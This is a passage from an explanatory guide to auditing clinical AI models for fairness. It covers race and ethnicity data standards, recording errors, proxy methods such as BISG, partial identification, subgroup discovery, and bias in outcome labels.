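Patients with missing data may also differ from the rest. Among 129,633 Stanford inpatients in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), the small group of unknown race had elevated mortality, possibly because the sickest patients are the least able to answer questions. An auditor who drops these patients loses a disproportionate share of the deaths, so reporting them separately is better.

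### The US federal categories

Many US hospital systems still offer the race and ethnicity categories of the 1997 federal standard, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced in March 2024. According to the Census Bureau (2024), the main changes are a single combined question on race and ethnicity, a new Middle Eastern and North African category, and a requirement to collect detailed answers. OMB (2024) requires federal agencies to draw up plans for adopting the new standard.

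The 2024 standard is formally in force, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard applied but postponed two deadlines. Federal data collections now have until 28 September 2029 to comply, six months later than before, according to the law firm Ogletree. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the Trump administration was reviewing the new categories and might not use them. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans.

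The administration has since proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, though Congress has the final say (NPR, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026). One likely effect, described in Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026), is weaker population figures for calculating disease rates by race. A hospital can compute sensitivity by group without a census, but it needs population figures to see which local groups are underrepresented among its patients, and some proxies for unrecorded race also depend on them.

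A change in race and ethnicity categories can create a false trend. The 1997 standard counts Middle Eastern and North African patients as White. When a hospital adopts a form that lists them separately, they are no longer counted as White, and the model's measured sensitivity for White patients may shift even though the model is the same. If the hospital stores the date and the list of options with each answer, an auditor can regroup the patients consistently.

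### How recording errors change a gap

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, but a fifth of the events recorded as B really belong to A. The measured sensitivity for B is then

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

and the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20. If some of A's recorded events belong to B as well, A's figure falls and the gap shrinks further. Let a be the share of events recorded as A that belong to B, and b the share recorded as B that belong to A. Then:

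Measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

The same formula works for PPV if a and b are shares of flagged patients.

Small groups suffer most, because even a low error rate in a large group can put many of the wrong patients into a small one. The comparison that *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites puts the record's sensitivity for Black patients at 70.9% and its specificity at 98.8%. Applying those rates to 1,000 events, with a true gap of 20 points between a group and everyone else, gives:

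| Group's true share of events | Events recorded for the group | Of these, wrongly recorded | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 117 | 10 | 17 points |
| 2% | 26 | 12 | 11 points |

In the smaller group, nearly half the recorded events belong to other patients, although the record mislabels only 1.2% of people outside the group.

The formula assumes that there are only two groups and that the errors have nothing to do with whether the model flagged the patient. If either assumption fails, errors can enlarge a gap:

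- **A third group.** Suppose the misrecorded fifth of B's events belong not to A but to multiracial patients, for whom sensitivity is 40%. B then appears to have 56%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 24.
- **Errors linked to the score.** Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sepsis cases, and the model flags 70 in each. Twenty of the flagged patients from B arrive too ill to speak, and clerks guess that they belong to A. Measured sensitivity is now 90 of 120 in A, or 75%, and 50 of 80 in B, or 62.5%. The whole gap of 12.5 points comes from the clerks' guesses.

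Cowden and colleagues also warn that errors could hide real disparities or create false ones, and that it is hard to predict which, since staff may assign multiracial patients to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A hospital can estimate a and b by asking a sample of patients, then divide the measured gap by 1 − a − b. In the first example, dividing 16 points by 0.8 gives the true gap of 20 points. The sample should include both flagged and missed cases so the auditor can check whether the error rate differs between them.

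### What broad categories hide

A record of a patient's race can be accurate but too coarse to reveal differences in performance. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where patients could describe themselves as, for example, "Asian" or "Asian – Chinese". It tests two established clinical scores and three models developed for the study, which predicted admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. It compares performance between four broad groups and between the 26 finer groups within them.

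The study evaluated its own models on the three outcomes using four performance measures, which gave 12 comparisons. In nine of them, performance varied more within the broad groups than between them, in some cases more than twice as much. The models performed significantly worse on all three outcomes for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital classifies as White, than for White patients overall. An audit by broad category would have included Brazilian patients in the group usually used as the benchmark.

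Small groups vary more by chance, which could have produced this pattern. Movva and colleagues therefore cut the broad groups down to about the size of the finer ones, and the result held. A more serious problem is that the Brazilian comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher where the outcome is more common. Brazilian patients were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, so part of the difference may reflect lower risk rather than worse predictions. Differences in outcome rates cannot fully explain the variation between finer groups, because AUROC also varied and did not correlate with those rates.

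The study covers one hospital, and only about 20% of its patients gave a detailed answer, so its findings about particular nationalities may not hold elsewhere. The case for collecting detail is still strong, because an auditor can merge Chinese and Indian patients into one group if the numbers are too small, but cannot separate them if the form offered only "Asian".

### What medical images lack

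Image datasets often contain little information about the patient. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined six public collections of heart ultrasound scans. As originally released, only one of the six reported age, sex, race and ethnicity, and two reported none of these. The collections that recorded sex used only the categories male and female.

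Feeney and colleagues filled some of the gaps by linking two collections back to hospital records. In the first, an earlier "Other" group consisted mostly of Asian patients and patients with no recorded race. In the second, a patient's recorded race could change between admissions, so they used the most frequent entry. A hospital auditing its own imaging model can make the same link through the patient identifier, which outside researchers often cannot do.

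Feeney and colleagues tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. There were 505 labelled scans from White patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients, and each test used only a fraction of them. For the three smaller groups, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value. One model's AUROC among Latino patients was 1.00 in two test sets and 0.00 in the third, which had three scans from Latino patients. The small difference in favour of women was not statistically significant. Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is insufficient evidence that either model is valid for these subgroups, but this does not show that the models fail.

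Rafferty and Rajan (2025) report in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that most public chest X-ray collections also do not document how staff took or processed the images. Yet a model they trained identified which of several collections an image came from with near-perfect accuracy. Diagnostic models can use the same traces of scanner and site. If two groups attend hospitals with different scanners, an auditor needs the scanner details to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the group.

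Skin tone may be the most important attribute to record for a model that reads photographs of skin or relies on pulse oximetry. Race is a poor substitute because skin tone varies widely within every racial group. The hospital would have to record skin tone separately, using a fixed scale and a consistent method.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

Alderman and colleagues set out the most detailed guidance on documenting such data. Their programme, STANDING Together, drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries and used several rounds of voting to settle on 29 recommendations. Eighteen concern the documentation of datasets and 11 concern their use. For a subgroup audit, these parts of the documentation matter most:

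- **Groups.** State which groups the dataset contains, how its creators defined them, and which expected groups are absent and why.
- **Recording.** Let patients report their own attributes wherever possible. Say who supplied each attribute, whether anyone merged or altered the categories, and what share of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".
- **Availability.** Include the attributes relevant to health outcomes. If they could identify or endanger someone, give totals for the group instead.
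- **Missing data.** Report how much is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups.
- **Measurement.** Name the devices and software behind each variable, and any known differences in accuracy between groups.
- **Change over time.** Describe changes in the population, in medical practice and in the way staff collect the data.

The recommendations represent expert consensus, and Alderman and colleagues do not test whether following them improves audits. They present the recommendations as prompts for inquiry rather than a checklist, and ask anyone who cannot meet an item to say so and explain why. The documentation items describe datasets rather than models in use, so a hospital must also record the threshold, the model version and whether the alert appeared.

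## Auditing without recorded demographic data

Some hospitals and health plans have no usable record of race or ethnicity for most patients. An auditor can estimate each patient's group from other information, calculate the range of performance gaps consistent with the data, or search for patients for whom the AI performs poorly without using demographic groups.

### Estimating race from surname and address

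The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities. It combines two census facts: how people with a given surname divide between racial groups, and where the members of each group live. For surname s and neighbourhood g, the probability that a person belongs to group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

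P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group, nationwide, that lives in the neighbourhood. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With invented figures for one patient:

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members in the neighbourhood | Per 100,000 of the group nationwide | Product | Probability |
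|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 2,400 of 40 million | 6 | 3.00 | 84.5% |
| White | 45% | 2,000 of 200 million | 1 | 0.45 | 12.7% |
| Other | 5% | 1,200 of 60 million | 2 | 0.10 | 2.8% |

The surname alone would give a 50% probability that the patient is Black, and the neighbourhood alone 43%. Together they give 84.5%, which is higher than either because both figures are far above the 13% of this invented country's population that is Black.

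The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives who share a surname may live near each other, which breaks this assumption. The method also needs a usable name and address for every patient, so the audit can leave out people with missing details.

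US regulators used BISG in a lending case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics questioned whether estimates of race could justify such a penalty, and comparisons with self-reported race in mortgage data suggested that the method overstated disparities.

### Why estimated groups distort the gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains where the exaggeration comes from. An auditor can assign each patient to the most likely group, often leaving out patients whose highest probability falls below a cutoff. Alternatively, the auditor can count each patient partly in every group, so that the patient above counts as 0.845 of a Black patient and 0.127 of a White one. A group's weighted sensitivity is then the sum of its probabilities over the flagged cases, divided by the sum over all cases.

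Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 sepsis cases. In North, 70 of the patients belong to group A and 30 to group B. In South, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where each patient lives, so assigning each patient to the more likely group puts all of North in A and all of South in B. The percentages in the first two rows below come from Chen and colleagues' examples about loan approvals, and the third row swaps the two groups' rates from the second.

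| Model's sensitivity | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with likeliest group | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 100% in North, 0% in South | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A: 70% in North, 20% in South; B: 80% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| A: 80% in North, 30% in South; B: 70% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Assigning each patient to the most likely group for their neighbourhood compares neighbourhoods rather than groups. Group B's patients in North, where the model works well, count towards group A's result, and A's patients in South count towards B's. Weighting patients by their probability of belonging to each group avoids this mistake, but it treats everyone in a neighbourhood as having the neighbourhood's average result. It therefore overstates the gap if B's patients do better than their neighbours from A, and understates it if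 they do worse.

Chen and colleagues give the exact error. For each group, the weighted rate is off by

−(average covariance between group membership and being flagged, within neighbourhoods) / (group's share of patients)

In the third row, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 points, or 2.1 points, in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by A's share of one half gives 4.2 points. Weighting therefore lowers A's estimated sensitivity by 4.2 points and raises B's by the same amount, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 21.6. This case should worry an auditor most, because the model serves group B worse than group A within the same neighbourhood and weighting hides part of that harm.

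Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they could compare estimates with self-reported race. When location was the only proxy, assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the minimum probability for assigning a group from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applications left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%.

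Weighting is exact if the flag is unrelated to race among people with the same proxies. An auditor who compares only how often the model flags each group could guarantee this by estimating race from all the model's inputs, because those inputs fully determine the flag. That requires a second dataset with race and all the same inputs, which few hospitals could find. It also doesn't work for sensitivity, which also depends on the patient's actual outcome. Measuring sensitivity requires the racial mix of patients who had the outcome, but BISG estimates the mix of residents. If sepsis is more common in group B, BISG's probabilities for B will be too low among patients with sepsis.

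Adjusting for other factors does not remove the error from using estimated race. Xin and colleagues show that using estimated race in a regression mixes the effects of the true groups and pulls gaps towards zero, much as mislabelled records do, even when the estimates look accurate overall. But in their data, which link North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, errors in the race estimates also varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, so the estimated gap could be too small or too large. BIRDiE, a newer method they review, corrects the bias by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known, but auditors cannot check this assumption without recorded race.

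When a hospital has only names and addresses, the weighted figure is better than the one produced by assigning each patient to their most likely group, but it needs to be checked against patients who have stated their race. A large gap that appears only when patients are assigned to their most likely group is weak evidence of anything beyond a difference between neighbourhoods.

### Comparing neighbourhoods directly

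An auditor can avoid guessing individual patients' demographics by comparing a model's performance across neighbourhoods grouped by income, deprivation or ethnic make-up, as researchers in Toronto did for an early warning system. This comparison can show that a model works worse for people from deprived areas, which is useful to know, but it is not reliable evidence of a gap between racial groups.

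Comparing neighbourhoods can overstate or understate the difference between groups. In the second row of the table above, sensitivity differs by 46 points between North and South but by only 10 between groups A and B. If instead the model caught 80% of cases in group A and 60% in group B in both neighbourhoods, sensitivity would be 74% in North and 66% in South. The neighbourhood comparison would then show a gap of 8 points, although the gap between groups is 20.

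### Race predicted from medical images

Scans are another possible source of data on race for imaging departments. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers could not find the feature that made this possible. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and breast density combined with age gave 0.61. The models still worked on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

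Some developers already fill in missing labels this way. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which is about training a fairer model rather than auditing one, reports an AUROC of 0.89 for race on a public chest X-ray collection, and an average error of about seven years in predicted age.

These figures make the classifiers look more useful for an audit than they would be, because even a low rate of false labels can outnumber the correct ones when a group is small, as happens in hospital records. A classifier with an AUROC of about 0.98 might correctly label 90% of Black patients and wrongly label 5% of all other patients as Black. In a hospital where 5% of patients are Black, more than half of the patients it labeled as Black would not be Black.

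Demographic predictions may also be less accurate at a new hospital. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested this on heart ultrasound videos. Models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the models were picking up other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the training data. The poor transfer conflicts with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that race prediction from X-rays held up across hospitals. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a race classifier works on a type of scan it has not been tested on.

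Even a fairly accurate classifier of patients' demographic group can mislead an audit, because it uses the same image as the diagnostic model being audited. A blurred scan can cause errors in both, and these linked errors can create an apparent performance gap between groups where none exists, as can the clerks' guesses described in the previous section.

Inferring race also raises an ethical objection. Some patients have chosen not to state their race, and others could misuse a tool that a hospital builds to infer it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported race so that auditors can check performance directly. They urge extreme caution with image-reading models and do not propose their own for audits. Their study covered only Asian, Black and White patients. It excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded ethnicity inconsistently, and other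 groups because they were too small.

### The range of gaps the data allow

Weighting and likeliest-group assignment can give very different estimates of the performance gap between groups from the same records, because those records do not determine the gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves this and calculates every gap consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification.

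When race is not recorded, an audit can start from two datasets. One, such as a hospital's records, contains the model's flags, the outcomes and some proxies for race, but not race itself. The other, such as a census, contains race and the same proxies, but no flags or outcomes. No shared identifier links a person's records across the two datasets.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 70 patients from group A and 30 from group B, and the model flags 30 of the 100. All the flagged patients could belong to A, or all could belong to B. In general, if a share p of the patients belongs to a group and the model flags a share q, the share who are both in the group and flagged lies between

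max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

The auditor works out these limits in each neighbourhood and adds them up. The result depends heavily on how well the neighbourhood predicts race:

| | Mixed neighbourhoods | Segregated neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| North, 30 of 100 flagged | 70 A, 30 B | 98 A, 2 B |
| South, 60 of 100 flagged | 30 A, 70 B | 2 A, 98 B |
| Share of A flagged | 0% to 60% | 28% to 32% |
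| Share of B flagged | 30% to 90% | 58% to 62% |
| Gap (B minus A) | −30 to +90 points | +26 to +34 points |

In the mixed case, the auditor cannot tell from the data which group the model flags more often. The range comes from missing information, so adding patients would reduce only the sampling error, which widens the range further. The range itself narrows only if the proxies come close to determining a patient's race or results, or if the auditor adds an assumption. If the auditor assumes that neighbours have the same chance of being flagged whatever their race, the range shrinks to a single value, 12 points, which is also the weighted estimate.

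Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range was wide and included both zero and the true gap, which was known from self-reported race. The data had no surnames, so the test does not show how wide the ranges would be with BISG.

Their medical example, which had much stronger proxies, concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. The researchers used data on 4,891 patients to build a model that identifies those who need more than 35 mg a week, then split the data in half to imitate a hospital without race records. With two genes that affect the dose as proxies, the whole range lay below zero for Asian patients, meaning the model was less likely to recognise a need for a high dose in them than in other patients. Adding current medications as a proxy showed that the model's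 sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for the rest. The direct comparison between White and Black patients stayed unclear throughout.

The genetic proxies worked well because they predict both race and dose. Few hospitals will have genetic data on every patient but no record of race, so most ranges in practice will probably be wide, like the mortgage ones. A wide range is still useful because it shows that any single estimate from the same proxies depends on an assumption. A range that excludes zero is good evidence of a gap, provided that the second dataset describes the right population. Census data may not, because the people from a neighbourhood who come to one hospital may have a different racial mix from the neighbourhood as a whole.

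### Joining records through a third party

The ranges are wide because the two datasets aren't matched person by person. A trusted third party can sometimes match them. Suppose an insurer or a public registry holds patients' self-reported race, and a hospital holds the scores and outcomes. Each sends its records to the third party under a coded identifier. The third party joins the records, calculates sensitivity and the other measures for each group, and returns only the group-level results, so the hospital never sees any patient's race and the insurer or registry never sees the scores.

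This arrangement avoids proxies, but it requires a legal basis for sharing the data, an identifier that works in both systems and an organisation that patients have reason to trust. Computing performance gaps on encrypted attributes could in principle replace the trusted organisation, but Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure protocols for doing so were lacking.

The third party also has to prevent its totals from identifying people. A common safeguard is to withhold any count below a minimum, such as 11. If a group has 15 sepsis cases, of which the model flagged 9 and missed 6, this rule withholds both counts. Withholding only one is often not enough, because anyone who knows the total and the 9 flagged cases can find the 6 by subtraction. The group's sensitivity has to be withheld too, because anyone who knows the total can calculate that 60% of 15 is 9.

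Small-cell suppression removes the groups a hospital knows least about. It can also mislead readers. If an audit lists missed cases only where there are at least 11, it may omit a small group with a high miss rate but include a large group with a low one, and a reader may take the blank for a good result. The third party can reduce these problems by pooling several years of data or merging related groups, and by stating which groups it left out because of their size. It can also use the exact counts internally and tell the hospital only whether a group's result meets a standard agreed in advance.

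### Searching for groups with poor performance

Subgroup discovery uses an algorithm to find sets of patients for whom the model performs badly, rather than measuring its performance for named groups. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that demographic groups may not be enough because a model can rely on breast density, hospital tubes or the brand of scanner, none of which an audit by sex or race would isolate.

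Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted an algorithm called DOMINO for this purpose. One of their tests used a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the audited model on a set of images and keep its predicted probabilities.
2. Pass the same images through a second, general-purpose model, CLIP, which turns each image into a long list of numbers describing its appearance. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, shortens the list.
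3. Sort the images into 15 groups so that the members of each have similar appearance and similar predictions. The algorithm judges how well an image fits a group by multiplying P(group) × P(appearance | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ. A larger γ gives the predictions more influence.
4. Choose γ. As it rises, the groups differ more in performance but eventually stop sharing recognisable characteristics. The researchers stopped just before that point, at 10 for the X-rays.
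5. Assign a fresh set of images to the existing groups and calculate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each.
6. Compare each group's recorded characteristics with those of all other patients to find out what its members have in common.

Only step 5 needs outcome labels, so a hospital can form the groups before it knows the diagnoses. To check the method, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, mostly those of patients with the disease, and trained a model on them. The algorithm found the resulting groups without any information about either mark. Real flaws may be subtler than these conspicuous ones.

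*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* extends the work using 223,228 chest X-rays, 22,281 of them for the final test. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 (0.90 in the abstract) across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded metadata such as age, sex, race and type of X-ray. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the metadata groups.

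The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups. In its worst group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, so the group consisted almost entirely of patients whom the model had flagged. Accuracy in such a group is nearly equal to PPV. The published figures for the whole test set imply a PPV of a little under 60%, so the group's accuracy of 61% adds little to those results. Without this group, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, hardly a wider spread than the metadata gave. Similarly, a group made up of low predictions will have low sensitivity because of how it was formed.

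Other discovered groups are more informative. One consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Grouping patients by recorded weight alone did not reveal this failure, because sensitivity among morbidly obese patients was 47%, the same as overall. Another group, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group and tested it on 200 X-rays that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, which suggests that the group reflected a real weakness, although the test was small.

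Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions in which the model was right only 5% of the time, so it must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. The groups they discovered matched the lesions' size and colour much better than they matched the patients' sex.

### Methods for tabular records

Many clinical models use laboratory values and diagnoses instead of images. An algorithm can audit these models by searching patients' recorded characteristics for groups in which performance differs. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) does this by adapting a method that psychologists use to find exam questions that are unfair to some test takers. The characteristics don't have to be demographic.

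To test age, for example, FairTree sorts patients from youngest to oldest and calculates each one's error, the prediction minus the outcome. It subtracts the average error from each and keeps a running total. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model overestimates risk in the young and underestimates it in the old, the total climbs and then falls. The algorithm divides the total's largest distance from zero by the standard deviation of the errors times √n, where n is the number of patients, and treats a result above 1.358 as significant at the 5% level.

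Suppose a model's errors for 400 patients have a standard deviation of 0.51, and average 0.1 above the overall mean in the younger half and 0.1 below it in the older half. The running total of deviations from the mean, from youngest to oldest, peaks at 200 × 0.1 = 20. Dividing this by 0.51 × √400 gives 1.96, which is large enough for FairTree to split the patients at the age where the total peaks. FairTree then runs a similar test on the squared errors to check whether predictions are more erratic in one part of the age range, and repeats the search within each half. At each step it picks the characteristic with the strongest result after correcting for multiple testing.

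In simulations with 500 people, Debelak found that FairTree detected a moderate bias against a minority of 100 in 91% of trials, but against a minority of 50 in only 32%. When two characteristics were correlated and only one caused the bias, FairTree always detected bias but identified the correct characteristic in 66% of trials. Debelak tested FairTree on simulations and census income data, so its performance on clinical models is unknown.

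*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes AFISP, which is closer to hospital use. AFISP produces readable descriptions of the kinds of patients for whom a model may perform worse. It found significant differences in performance when applied to a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. It also handled larger searches than earlier algorithms could.

### How far to trust a discovered group

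A group found by an algorithm matters only if it reappears in new patients. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one set of images and measured performance on another, which guards against findings due purely to chance. Poorly performing X-ray groups also turned up repeatedly when they restarted the algorithm from different random settings. But both sets of images came from the same collection, and no test showed whether the groups would reappear at another hospital or after a change of scanner.

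The groups an auditor finds also depend on the model used in the search. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the search again found the group of flagged patients with 61% accuracy and a group linked to pacemakers. Most of the others changed. Four of the new groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before, and the group of heavy men no longer appeared. An auditor should run the search with more than one model and give most weight to the groups that recur.

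Clinicians may not be able to tell what the images in a group have in common. Seven of the 15 groups in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* had descriptions that included "unknown", although the dataset was unusually well documented. Two groups were both described as support devices plus something unknown, yet the model caught 39% of cases in one and 15% in the other. The paper suggests that specialists examine such images for a shared feature and that the hospital send patients in the group for manual review if the specialists find none. Manual review is a reasonable precaution where a missed case would be serious, but staff could not explain to a patient why the software had singled them out.

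Subgroup discovery cannot determine whether a model discriminates. The same X-ray data included recorded race, and among the groups defined by metadata, Black patients showed the largest disparity. Sensitivity for them was 60%, compared with 47% overall, and specificity was 89%, compared with 94%. None of the discovered groups corresponded to Black patients, so a hospital that relied on the algorithm alone would have missed this disparity. If the algorithm did find a poorly served group, the hospital would still have to ask the patients in it their race, and ask a sample of other patients for comparison.

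## Outcome labels and their errors

An auditor who knows every patient's group can still get the wrong answer if the outcome labels are wrong. The labels usually come from diagnoses, positive tests or billing codes, because a hospital rarely knows for certain who had a disease. These records can be missing or mistaken more often in one group than in another.

### Where the labels come from

| Source | Usual delay | How errors can differ between groups |
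|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Days to weeks after discharge, or months for insurers' claims | Codes repeat clinicians' missed diagnoses, and patients who return to a different hospital drop out of the count |
| Laboratory results | Minutes to days | Patients whom nobody tested usually count as healthy |
| Chart review | Weeks, depending on reviewers' time | Notes may be thinner or less sympathetic for some groups |
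| Clinicians' judgement, such as whether a death within a year would surprise them | None | The assumptions that shaped a patient's care also shape the label |
| Death records | None for deaths in hospital, weeks to more than a year for others | Registries miss deaths abroad and people whose names or birth dates do not match |

Many models predict outcomes that are easier to dispute than death, such as sepsis or depression. A label can also measure the wrong thing, as when health care costs are used as a measure of illness.

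Auditors often treat chart review as the best available source of outcome labels, though it is slow and imperfect. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) cites labelling times of up to 10 minutes for a discharge summary and 2 to 15 minutes for a medical image. Reviewers also disagree. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023), reviewers extracting details from emergency department charts had a median kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

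Reviewers depend on what clinicians wrote. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a review, cites a study in which the odds of having a negative description in their notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for others. Reviewers also cannot find a disease that nobody tested for or described.

### When clinicians diagnose one group less often

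Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with a disease, but clinicians diagnose 90 in A and 60 in B. The model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group, plus a few of the undiagnosed patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged | 2 | 5 |
| Measured sensitivity | 72 of 90, or 80% | 48 of 60, or 80% |
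| True sensitivity | 74% | 53% |

An auditor who relies on diagnoses finds no gap, although the model misses 26 cases in group A and 47 in group B. The audit also counts the five undiagnosed patients the model correctly flagged in B as false alarms. A calibration check can miss the same problem. If the predicted risks in each group add up to its number of diagnoses, the O/E ratio is 1 in both, but measured against the true cases it would be 1.11 in A and 1.67 in B.

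Let d be the share of cases that clinicians diagnose, and u the share of undiagnosed cases that the model flags. Then:

True sensitivity = d × measured sensitivity + (1 − d) × u

An auditor may be able to estimate d, for example from a population survey, while knowing nothing about u. Setting u to 0 and then to 1 gives a range of 72% to 82% for group A and 48% to 88% for group B. The true gap could therefore range from 34 points in A's favour to 16 points in B's.

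In practice, u is likely to be low because many models rely on the same tests that clinicians use for diagnosis. Prasad and colleagues built a sepsis model on data from 1,164 emergency patients. Of the patients without sepsis, 51% had no result for lactate, a blood test for severe illness, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. They also describe another sepsis algorithm whose developers replaced missing results with −9,999, an impossibly low lactate value that would suggest the patient was not severely ill.

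When a clinician does not suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test, the model gives a low score, which reassures the clinician, who still orders no test. Prasad and colleagues call this an awareness deadlock. If the patient has sepsis but is never diagnosed, the audit counts the low score as correct.

Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in images against deliberately corrupted labels. On a collection of face photographs, the measured gap was 11.4 points at 50% corruption, when the true gap was 5.5. At 75% corruption, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0.

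### Unequal testing

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when datasets label untested patients as healthy, as many sepsis datasets do. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a lower chance of being tested at the same level of risk. A healthier group may need fewer tests, so a difference in rates does not prove undertesting.

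In simulations, models were trained on the incomplete labels and evaluated against the true ones. When one group had riskier characteristics, undertesting that group created a performance gap that grew with the amount of undertesting. Undertesting the lower-risk group created a much smaller gap, at most 0.01 in AUROC, because that group had fewer cases to miss. Gaps also appeared when the same characteristics implied different risks in the two groups.

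In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and White patients in emergency departments in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched visits on age, sex, main complaint and the triage nurse's urgency rating, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Ann Arbor |
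|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Before matching, the difference in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, so the matched factors account for most of it, and the remaining difference is small. Black patients in Boston received about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched White patients. If 8% of Black patients' infections went unrecorded as a result, and a model flagged none of the unrecorded infections, a measured sensitivity of 80% would mean a true sensitivity of about 74%. The error is probably smaller, since clinicians are more likely to skip the test when infection seems unlikely.

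It is also unclear which group receives the right number of tests. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether one group was undertested or the other was overtested. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.7 million emergency visits by patients sent home after problems such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of related tests, which the researchers suggest may reflect overtesting of White patients. Unnecessary tests mostly come back negative, so they would cause few label errors.

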